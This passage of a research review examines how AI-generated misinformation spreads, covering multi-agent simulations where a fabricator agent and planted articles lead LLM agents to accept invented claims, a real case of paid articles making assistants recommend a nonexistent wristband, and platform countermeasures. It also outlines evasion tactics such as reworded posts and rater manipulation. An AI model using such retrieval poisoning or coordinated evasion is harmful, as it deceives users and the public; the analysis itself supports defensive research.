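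The agreement with Centola is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard prompt described each agent as tending to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do. The need for reinforcement was therefore partly written into the prompt. The researchers also tested a temperature at which the claim sometimes spread and sometimes failed, where the shape of the network can make the most difference. These agents almost never adopted the claim without reinforcement and almost always did with it, a combination that favours clustering in the model by Wan and colleagues.

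### How many sources it takes

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 false claims about things that do not exist and tested them on groups of six agents. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five had to assess it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web for the claim, read its contacts' messages, gave a verdict and updated a private memory. Agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

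When Yu and colleagues simply asked the ten models about the claims, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group, the average acceptance rate among the five honest agents ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and the layout of the network. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, GPT-5.5 50% and Qwen3-32B 94.5%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

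With five honest agents running on Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of fabricators from one to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%. The layout of the network also hardly affected the final acceptance level for this model. Both results probably occurred because one fabricator's articles could reach every agent. Every agent searched for the exact claim in every round, and the simulated web initially contained nothing about the invented thing.

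Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in China in which paid services posted many articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it. A person who searched for the wristband and found only praise might also have believed it was real.

A single source had much less effect in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 200 agents imitate Reddit users with known views on abortion, then added other agents that always argued against the majority. Adding five or 20 agents made no detectable difference. An effect appeared at 40 and grew at 80 and 160. Forty agents are one for every five simulated users, and matching that ratio on a platform with 50 million users would take 10 million accounts.

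But the number of accounts may matter mainly because it determines how many people see the posts. In a separate run, He and colleagues placed one opposing agent among 50 simulated users and varied how many of them saw its posts. The share opposed to abortion was 10.4% when nobody saw the posts and 42.9% when everyone did, but 80 agents that posted only every eighth round had almost no lasting effect. In this simulation, one account that everybody reads would shift opinion more than dozens that few people notice.

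### After the source leaves

Yu and colleagues also silenced the fabricator after five rounds and left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level in both models they tested. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found the same persistence among agents that could not search the web. They gradually increased the share of agents that permanently believed a forecast of the next day's temperature, up to 40%, and then reduced that share to zero. Once all the agents believed the forecast, they kept believing it even when no permanent believers remained. However, each agent's prompt at that stage stated that the agent currently believed the claim and that all its peers did too. The agents also never learned what the temperature turned out to be.

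In the simulation by He and colleagues, more of the agents' effect persisted when they were removed later. Removing the 80 agents after ten rounds left the opposing share only 1 point above its usual level, while removing them after 30 rounds left it 5.5 points higher.

People forget arguments, and most of the persuasive effect in the British chatbot experiments had faded after a month. An agent that reads a written summary of its past conclusions before every decision does not forget them in the same way, unless someone edits the summary.

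Yu and colleagues tried four remedies on the Qwen3-8B groups. The first two in the table applied from the start, and the last two began after the fabricator had left.

| Remedy | Average acceptance at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original background pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
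| Sending a correction to every agent | 27.8% |

The official labels probably failed because the labelled pages did not mention the invented thing, so they could not contradict the claim. A refuting article could work only if it appeared among the three search results each agent saw. The direct correction reached every agent, yet more than a quarter of verdicts still favoured the claim. The two remedies that worked also require someone to know which claim is false.

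### Simulated people and assumed persuasion

He and colleagues ran their main experiment on four topics, with 80 opposing agents on each. The share of simulated users opposed to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points and the share opposed to abortion by 12.5, but the share opposed to feminism rose by only 0.5. On Brexit, where the agents argued in favour, support rose by 21.5 points.

The paper attributes the differences to the strength of the consensus, with a weak consensus on capitalism. The baseline fits this explanation poorly, because without the added agents 89.4% of simulated users ended up in favour of capitalism, a larger majority than for abortion (84.5%) or feminism (79.5%). Another possible explanation is that the underlying language model writes anti-capitalist posts more readily than anti-feminist ones, in which case the experiment measured the model's training as much as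 public opinion.

*IO Factory*, a simulator for whole influence campaigns, makes its assumptions about persuasion explicit. In Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, 10,000 simulated "civilians" use a social platform, with or without 1,000 AI-run campaign accounts. Whenever the simulator records that a civilian has seen a relevant post, a language model rates the post, and the civilian's view on a scale from 0 to 10 changes by

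p × τ × u × r × λ × d × c.

p is the rated persuasiveness of the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how readily that civilian changes. The factor r discounts repeated exposure to the same post, λ is the update rate for the topic, d is the direction of the argument, and c is the rater's confidence. With invented values of 0.5 for p, 0.6 for τ, 0.1 for λ, 0.8 for c and 1 for the rest, one post moves a civilian by 0.024 points, and doubling λ doubles that shift.

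Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, and in a separate set of 13 it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. The direction of the effects was consistent enough to rule out chance, but their size depends on λ and other settings, which the researchers chose rather than estimated from people's behaviour. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts showed only that the software works at that scale. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

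### When later models learn from the result

AI output could also influence people over a longer period, if it changes what they write and developers train the next models on that writing. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop with two quantities. The average error in what people believe is e, and the error in what AI systems tell them is q. From one round to the next,

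e(t + 1) = m × e(t) + b × q(t)

q(t + 1) = γ × q(t) + (1 − γ) × e(t).

The second equation describes retraining, where γ is the weight on earlier training data and the rest comes from what people now write. In the first, m measures the error that people pass to each other and b the error they take from AI:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ).

People get a share μ of their information from AI, and they correct or forget a share δ of their errors each round. The network amplifies errors by a factor α as people repeat them, and someone filters out a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. Errors die out over time if

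m + b < 1.

In words, if people and AI systems start with the same amount of error, people must have less error one round later. The retraining weight γ changes how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which happens. The following values are invented for illustration, with δ = 0.2.

| Amplification (α) | Share of information from AI (μ) | Share of AI error filtered (κ) | m + b | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
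| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | Die out |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | Die out |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | Grow |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.10 | Grow |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.98 | Die out |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | Die out |

Bos and Bosi conclude that heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering, at least where the network would be stable without AI. Their formula does not support this. It can be rearranged as

m + b = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)],

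where the square brackets hold a weighted average of α and 1 − κ. Since 1 − κ is never above 1, a network that is stable without AI stays stable at any level of AI use, even with no filter. In an unstable network, more AI use actually helps, as the last row of the table shows, because the model amplifies what people tell each other but not what AI tells them.

The AI in these equations also only averages existing errors, without adding new ones. If every new model added some errors, a stable network would settle at a permanent level of error instead of returning to zero. That seems a more realistic worry than runaway growth, but that level would depend on quantities that Bos and Bosi do not estimate.

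### Whether the results apply to people

Some of these studies describe how AI agents behave, and others use agents or equations to predict what people will do.

| Study | Finding about agents or a simulation | Prediction about people |
|---|---|---|
| Hitz and colleagues | Lower thresholds in a choice experiment | Wider spread in mixed networks |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | Thresholds, clustering and persistence | None |
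| Yu and colleagues | Acceptance, persistence and corrections | None |
| He and colleagues | Shifts among 200 simulated users | Coordinated agents can steer public opinion |
| Olejnik and colleagues | Shifts under a chosen persuasion rule | None |
| Bos and Bosi | Stability condition for a set of equations | When errors in public belief grow |

Hitz and colleagues provide the best comparison with humans, since people and models faced the same choices. But the people and agents interacted only in simulations, and choosing an option in a survey is easier than adopting it in practice.

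He and colleagues checked their simulated users against the Reddit data in two ways. The agents usually expressed their assigned stances, and they matched the real users' changes in stance over time more closely than agents without such profiles did. Neither check tested whether an agent gives way to an opposing argument when the person it imitates would. The simulation treats users whose past posts varied in stance as easier to persuade, but some of those users may simply have enjoyed arguing.

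The agents also have few other demands on their attention. Those in Banerjee and Moghaddas' study considered only one claim, and those in Yu and colleagues' study looked up the claim ten times. By contrast, many people in the eight-week covert experiment never saw the subject mentioned. *IO Factory* comes closer to a real platform, because a post has no effect until it appears in a civilian's feed or search results and the simulator records an exposure. Still, about half of its civilians interacted with a campaign account, a share that few real influence operations could expect to reach. Oda and colleagues placed automated accounts among real users on Reddit, but those accounts gave awards. Similar field experiments could test the simulations' predictions if the accounts made arguments instead.

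The 20% share of agents in Hitz and colleagues' simulations is also an assumption, and no reliable count of agents on the major platforms seems to exist. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an estimate that about a third of newly published web text is AI-generated or AI-assisted, but this doesn't measure the share of agents, because someone who has a chatbot tidy up a post still decides what to believe and share. Even a count of agent accounts would not show how many people follow them. If agents ran 20% of accounts but made up only 1% of the accounts that people follow, they would have far less influence on people than the simulations suggest.

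Agents' thresholds already matter when people ask an assistant to search on their behalf. Someone who asks which wristband to buy may see only the assistant's recommendation, and a few planted articles may be enough to change that recommendation.

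## Interventions that slow the spread

Platforms can intervene at every step from posting to persuasion by removing the accounts that post, showing posts to fewer people, attaching corrections or labels, and making sharing harder. The same cut in sharing has a larger effect on content that already spreads well. If a platform cuts the sharing rate R from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected cascade falls from 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A cut from 0.3 to 0.2 shrinks it only from 1.43 people to 1.25.

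Most real measures prevent a percentage of shares. A prompt that stops one share in ten lowers an R of 0.9 to 0.81 and the expected cascade from 10 people to 5.3. An operator would have to publish 90% more posts to reach the same number of sharers. At an R of 0.23, the average for the tweets that Goel and colleagues followed, the same prompt shrinks the cascade from 1.30 people to 1.26, and the operator would need only 3% more posts. Small obstacles to sharing therefore work best against popular rumours and have almost no effect on large numbers of machine-written posts that hardly anyone passes on. But removing half of those posts halves the number of sharers at any R below 1.

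### Limits on sharing

The most drastic limit is to remove reshared posts from people's feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, tested this on Facebook around the 2020 American election. They randomly assigned consenting users to three months of either an ordinary feed or one without reshares from friends, Groups or Pages. Reshares make up about a quarter of the posts in Facebook feeds, according to R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*. Feeds without them contained much less political news, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third.

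The two groups did not detectably differ in polarisation or political attitudes. Tech Policy Press reports no detectable difference in other outcomes, including how accurate people thought various factual claims were, whether they considered the election legitimate and whether they supported political violence. Removing reshares does have a drawback, because they carry accurate news as well as false stories. Participants without reshares knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues are unsure whether that would hold for all users.

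The experiment changed the participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds. Someone whose feed had no reshares could still hear about a viral story from a friend who had seen it reshared, which a platform-wide ban on resharing would prevent. The participants were also unusually heavy users, and those with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. The result is good evidence that seeing reshares for three months had little effect on a person's own views, but weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could reshare anything.

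A ban on reshares applies to every post, so rewording a message doesn't get around it. An operator could have other accounts publish the same claim as new posts, which takes almost no effort when a model writes them. But each account would need its own audience, because nobody else could reshare its posts to their own followers.

WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it limits forwarding regardless of content. Since 2019, it has let users forward a message to at most five chats at a time. In April 2020 it reduced this to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards, and it later reported a 70% drop in such messages. Some people may have copied the text into a new message instead, which resets the count, and the company's figure doesn't separate false messages from other messages.

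Even a limit of five chats may not stop a popular message, because a chat can be a large group. Suppose each person who forwards a message sends it to five groups of 200 people, and one recipient in 200 forwards it again. R is then 5 × 200 × 1/200, or 5. With a limit of one group, R is 1, the point at which a cascade can sustain itself. In 2019, Philipe Melo and colleagues simulated the five-chat limit with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that it delayed the spread considerably but did not stop the most viral content. A delay still helps if fact-checkers use the time. But the limit slows urgent and accurate warnings just as much, and it hardly affects an operator whose accounts send each group a freshly written message.

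A milder measure is to prompt people to open an article or consider whether its headline is accurate before they share it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2025) concludes that political content goes viral because people skim headlines and previews rather than reading the articles. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, cite research in which reminders about accuracy improved people's ability to tell false information from true by 10% to 20%.

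The effects on a real platform seem to be smaller. Hause Lin and colleagues showed accuracy reminders as advertisements in an experiment with 33 million Facebook users. In the hour after seeing one, people who had recently shared misinformation were 2.6% less likely to share more of it. If a prompt lowered R by that percentage, the expected cascade would shrink by 19% at an R of 0.9 and by less than 1% at an R of 0.23. A prompt at the moment of sharing might do more than an advertisement. Prompts barely hinder legitimate speech, and they work however a message is worded because they act on the people who share it. But people running fake accounts can click past them. The Facebook experiment measured sharing, so it does not show whether the reminders changed what anyone believed.

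### Removing accounts

In the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, including those of influential followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), by Stefan McCabe and colleagues, studied the effect using a panel of more than 500,000 active users.

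*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts linking to misinformation dropped sharply after Twitter removed the accounts. The removed accounts could no longer post, and their followers had less to reshare. Some of the remaining users who regularly spread false claims also left Twitter voluntarily.

McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the effect of the removals, because the attack, the news coverage of it and the suspension of Donald Trump's account all happened within days of each other. The sharing of misinformation might have declined anyway. It fell as soon as Trump won the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed fairly high until 6 January, while he disputed his defeat. People may also have been less willing to repeat claims about a stolen election once those claims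 had led to violence.

The decline on Twitter may overstate the overall decline. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that after removals, users consistently move to services such as Telegram and Gab, where they may share just as much misinformation. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* calls research on such removals inconsistent, partly because people who move can end up seeing more radical material. The decline on Twitter may also be temporary. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine content from a group of prominent right-wing accounts, which had included Trump's, fell sharply after the removals and then partly recovered. McCabe and colleagues' main results are about what people shared, and a drop in sharing doesn't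 show that anyone stopped believing the claims.

The removals worked as well as they did because many of the accounts had large followings. A language model can write a replacement account's posts in seconds, but it can't bring the followers back. An operator with thousands of accounts that nobody follows loses much less from removals.

Removing accounts makes each post more expensive. For example, a $5 account that publishes 500 posts before the platform removes it would add one cent to the cost of each post, while one removed after 50 posts would add ten cents.

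Varied wording can defeat a filter that looks for repeated text. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look instead for unusual coordination between accounts, which doesn't require deciding what is true. They expect operators to respond by training AI swarms to imitate real grassroots campaigns, so their aim is to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, not to prevent them.

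Fake accounts that imitate real campaigners would put those campaigners at risk of being removed by mistake. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 0.5% of the real accounts. It would flag 90,000 fake accounts and about 500,000 real ones. The platform could use the flags to decide which accounts to check, but automatically removing every flagged account would silence more than five real users for each fake account removed.

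### Showing posts to fewer people

A platform can also leave a post up and rank it lower. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. For several months around the 2020 election, the researchers reduced what participants saw from these sources in their feeds by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. The average user had seen little of it to begin with.

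*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a similar experiment with 23,377 users. The experiment cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also had no measurable effects, including on belief in false claims.

The reshare experiment and these two ran during the same election, so they may all have missed the same effects. Opinions about Trump and Biden were already firm, and a few months may be too short for changes to a feed to affect someone's views. But if removing 70% of the content from untrustworthy sources does not change beliefs, adding a similar amount of AI-generated material to the same feeds probably would not either. The experiments are weaker evidence about new subjects on which few people have made up their minds, or about increases much larger than the amounts removed.

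Repeating these experiments with AI-generated content would be difficult. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that independent researchers can't change how the big platforms rank posts and that partnerships like the one with Meta are rare. They propose Bluesky as an alternative, because it lets outsiders build and test their own feeds and moderation tools.

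Broad demotion can hurt legitimate publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, but the decline affected news in general. When Facebook reversed the policy in 2025, reactions to news increased again, especially for low-quality sources. Turning off ranking also has drawbacks. In another of the 2020 experiments that Tech Policy Press summarises, a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds.

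Demoting a source works even if it keeps rewording its articles, but a new account or website has no record to judge. A platform could withhold recommendations from all new accounts until they have built up a record. That would make large numbers of cheap accounts much less useful, but real newcomers would also find it harder to reach an audience.

### Community Notes

Estimates of how well Community Notes work range from a 62% cut in reposts to no detectable effect. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things.

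*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) compared posts that displayed a fact-checking note with similar posts whose notes never appeared. Posts with a note received 62% fewer reposts in the hours after it went up. On average, posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear.

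In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much notes reduce a post's spread, both after the note appears and over the post's whole life. They studied 6,757 posts that received notes between March and June 2023. They compared each one with a group of other posts, weighted so that the group's reposts, likes, replies and views had grown in the same way until the note appeared. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. The effect depended heavily on when the note appeared.

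| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The overall effect is smaller still, because most misleading posts never display a note. Notes appeared on about a fifth of the false posts that AFP had fact-checked. If notes cover the same share of all false posts and cut total reposts of the posts they cover by 11.6%, reposts of all false posts would fall by about 2%. If the posts with notes were three times as popular as the others, the fall would be about 5%.

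A change that small is hard to detect, which helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that the feature reduced retweets or likes. The study compared misleading tweets from before and after Community Notes became public. Its data also ended in April 2023, when notes were less effective than they later became. In the 2024 study, a note cut later reposts by about 25% in the first two months after the launch and by about 70% in the last month studied.

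Community Notes reduce a post's views much less than they reduce its reposts. Views fall by 13.5% after a note appears and by 5.5% overall. Slaughter and colleagues' averages imply that more than a third of a noted post's views came after the note was attached, so a note may do more good by correcting the people who see the post than by reducing how many see it. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts, regardless of their politics. Unlike the studies of sharing, this experiment provides direct evidence about belief, though only about particular posts and not people's wider political views.

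A community note affects the account behind a post less than the post itself. Authors were more likely to delete posts that displayed notes (17.3% compared with 9.8%), but their followers tend to stay, as the title of *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) indicates. The account's next false story therefore starts with much the same audience.

X has tried to make notes faster and more common by letting AI systems propose them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86% since September 2025. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the displayed notes. It typically received posts from its largest feed of candidates when they were about three hours old, early enough to propose a note before a typical post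 has received half its reposts, though human contributors then need more time to rate the note. Miller and colleagues work on the system they evaluated, and they measured how many notes appeared but not how many reposts those notes prevented.

In February 2026 X also began having its Grok model draft notes for contributors to improve, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Facebook therefore depends more on the speed and coverage of notes than it did during the 2020 experiments.

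AI can write more Community Notes, but people still have to rate them. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision in June 2026 had fewer. A note on a famous fake gets those ratings quickly, but notes on a thousand differently worded posts with 50 views each probably never will. X automatically copies a note to other posts that contain the same image or link, but reworded text has no exact match to find.

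An operator could also manipulate the ratings on Community Notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the rating system and found that it could break down completely if between 5% and 20% of raters acted in bad faith, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Coordinated raters could suppress the notes they targeted while leaving other notes largely unaffected. Nobody has shown this happening on X at that scale, but an operator with a few thousand convincing fake accounts would gain more by using them to rate notes than by having them post without an audience, and the attack would also suppress accurate corrections by real people.

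### Labels on AI-generated content

Labeling a post as AI-generated might make readers less likely to be persuaded by it, believe it or share it, even though the label doesn't indicate whether the post is true. The evidence differs for each effect.

Labeling content as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them did not significantly change this. It also did not change how accurate people thought the arguments were or whether they intended to share them. Disclosure did not change how persuasive Chen and colleagues' chatbot was either.

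Labels do seem to affect belief in news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people considered headlines labeled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The results of the two experiments may differ because readers can judge an argument about tuition fees on its merits but usually have to trust someone that a reported event happened. On TikTok, labels reduced engagement with posts, according to *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, though this doesn't show that fewer viewers believed the posts.

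The larger problem is that covert operators won't label their own posts, so platforms have to detect them. Chrysidis and colleagues tested image detectors and general AI models on pictures from X and found that both became worse at telling AI-generated images from real ones as image generators improved. Text gives detectors even less to examine, and a label for any AI assistance would also apply to posts by people who used a chatbot only to correct their grammar. If labels mostly ended up on honest users' posts, they would reduce trust in those posts and might make unlabelled propaganda look more human.

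### Combining measures

Since each measure has gaps, platforms might do better by combining several. Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated this using 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 election. They fitted a model of viral spread to 454 bursts of activity, then changed the model to represent different measures and counted how many posts about the stories remained.

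| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Removing all posts about a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing all posts about a story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Lowering a story's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
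| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The first three rows show results for a platform that catches every story. The modest combination is more realistic, because the platform slows only 5% of stories, after two hours, and later removes a fifth of those. It also uses prompts that cut sharing by 10%, keeps existing bans in place, and bans verified accounts and accounts with more than 100,000 followers after three false stories.

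The results for prompts are close to what the cascade formula gives at an R of 0.78, where a 10% cut in sharing shrinks the expected cascade by 26%. They therefore apply to stories that were already spreading well, the kind Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose for their data. At the same R, the 2.6% reduction from the Facebook advertisements would shrink a cascade by only about 8%. A good part of the modest combination's effect comes from its prompts, so it would achieve a reduction of less than 53% if real prompts are that weak. The figure for lowering virality is harder to apply because the 10% refers to a quantity in the model that no platform can adjust directly.

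Removing every post about a story catches reworded versions as long as they use the same names and keywords, but it also removes news reports and rebuttals. Bans aimed at influencers with large followings would affect campaigns like Storm-1516, which relies on them, but would miss a network of small accounts.

The simulated accounts never changed their behaviour in response to the interventions. A real operator would need slightly more than twice as many posts, from accounts with similar followings, to make up for a 53% reduction. The simulation also counted posts, so even the 63% reduction does not show how many people would have changed their minds.

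## An estimate for a whole population

If a platform halves the reach of each of an operator's posts, the operator can make up the loss by using AI to publish twice as many, provided the extra posts reach new readers. The effect of AI on public opinion therefore depends on whether the number of people persuaded grows in proportion to the amount of content.

### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that AI-generated content would add little to the misinformation people consume, because demand limits consumption. On their account, extra supply matters only if false stories are scarce or if people want some they can't find. Neither seems true, since the internet is full of free false stories that hardly anyone notices. A small, very active group consumes most misinformation. Its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions,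 but they have no special access to misinformation.

AI could also make false stories more convincing, but Simon and colleagues reply that it can improve reliable news too. They estimate that misinformation would need a 20 to 100 times larger gain in appeal to offset the gain in reliable news. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable articles for every one to five misleading ones. If AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, that person reads one more reliable article. Misleading articles would have to become 20% to 100% more appealing for the person to read one more of those. But this comparison treats all articles as equally important, and one believable lie about where to vote could matter more than many accurate articles.

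Simon and colleagues argue that the main cost of personalised messages is reaching people, and that better writing does not reduce this cost. Tailoring also added little to persuasiveness in the British chatbot experiments.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted harm had not happened. They note that flooding the internet with AI misinformation works only if AI helps false content more than reliable content, people see the false content, and it persuades them. They consider getting people's attention the main bottleneck. They accept that AI content could have more influence on subjects with little other content available, and that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them. The 2023 essay had set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling it speculative.

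Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that misinformation also serves to wear down shared standards of truth, which leaves people uncertain and distrustful. If so, it could do harm without changing anyone's position on an issue, and an estimate of persuasion would miss that harm. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is closer to Simon and Altay's view, but expects AI to matter most for groups that used to lack the means to produce propaganda and for states that can build their preferred narratives into AI systems.

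The demand argument also applies better to false stories than to persuasion in general. A campaign can use true but one-sided arguments, and people who would never look for a conspiracy theory may read them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with many news outlets.

### Competition for attention

In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012), Weng and colleagues modelled how memes, meaning ideas or phrases that people pass on, spread when people can read only some of what they receive. Simulated users share messages over a network, and no message is better than any other. A few still become hugely popular while most disappear, much as on Twitter. The team varied how much attention was available by changing how long simulated users kept each post, according to Indiana University's account, *Whether tweets live or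 die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012).

If posts compete on equal terms, an operator's share of attention is roughly its share of posts. If an operator that writes 1% of all posts starts publishing ten times as many, and everyone else posts as before, its share of attention rises to 10/109, or about 9.2%. If everyone publishes ten times as many, its share stays at 1%. Being able to generate text easily therefore helps an operator much more before others can do the same.

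*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013) simplifies this model so that each new post replaces whatever was on the followers' screens. Under certain conditions, competition alone brings the sharing rate R close to 1. This is because, if a fraction m of all posts is new and the rest are reshares, each new post leads to an average of 1/m posts in total, so R = 1 − m. When 10% of posts are new, R is 0.9. If AI raises that fraction to 20% and people post no more overall, R falls to 0.8 and the average cascade is half as large.

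Real users also divide their attention. *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (2012) found that the typical time Twitter users take to respond to a link is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow. Someone who follows ten times as many accounts responds within about a tenth of the time or not at all, probably because newer posts push the link out of sight.

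Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, studied a period in which the volume of posts really did grow. Tweets containing the 50 most popular hashtags doubled from two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016. The average hashtag's peak stayed about the same, but its time in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours to 11.9. Their model explains this with

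growth of a topic = production rate × current volume × (1 − fatigue − competition),

where fatigue reflects how much people have recently seen about the topic and competition reflects the volume of other topics. When people produce and consume content faster, topics rise sooner and bore people sooner, without becoming more popular at their peak.

### How much AI text people read

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is still much lower than an estimate reported in 2022 by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed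 the web yet* (2025).

Other counts vary with what they include. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure at 33% for pages entirely in English. Both used the same web archive and detector, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors and left out very short pages. Pew's figure rises to more than a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew could date only 10% to 15% of pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), citing the marketing agency Graphite, reports that the AI share of new articles, blog posts and lists has stayed near 50% for over a year.

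Social media may have less AI-generated content. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.5% for Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, compared with about 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora.

AI text is most common on pages that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most connected group. The two least connected groups account for about four-fifths of the growth since 2021. Someone who clicked links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the roughly 900 most connected sites. Weighting each group by that reader's time lowers the overall AI share from 24% to between roughly 16% and 21%, assuming the groups with no published figure fall between their neighbours.

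Search engines narrow the audience further. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classed 20.9% of archived sites as mostly AI-written, compared with 13.6% of sites in Bing's results for how-to questions. Part of this gap may reflect growth in AI-written sites, since the Bing searches date from 2025 and the archived sites from 2026. About two-thirds of the searches still returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* reports that Graphite found people had written 86% of the top-ranking pages in Google. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but has not measured their traffic.

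Attention isn't completely fixed, however. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared readers of a news site with and without AI answers to their searches. Those with AI answers opened 14% more text, an average of 1,953 words rather than 1,710. Of the 243 extra words, 126 were in the AI answers themselves and nearly half were in articles. But the study counted all the words in everything people opened, whether or not they read to the end.

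### Three scenarios for 100 million adults

The average change in a population's views is

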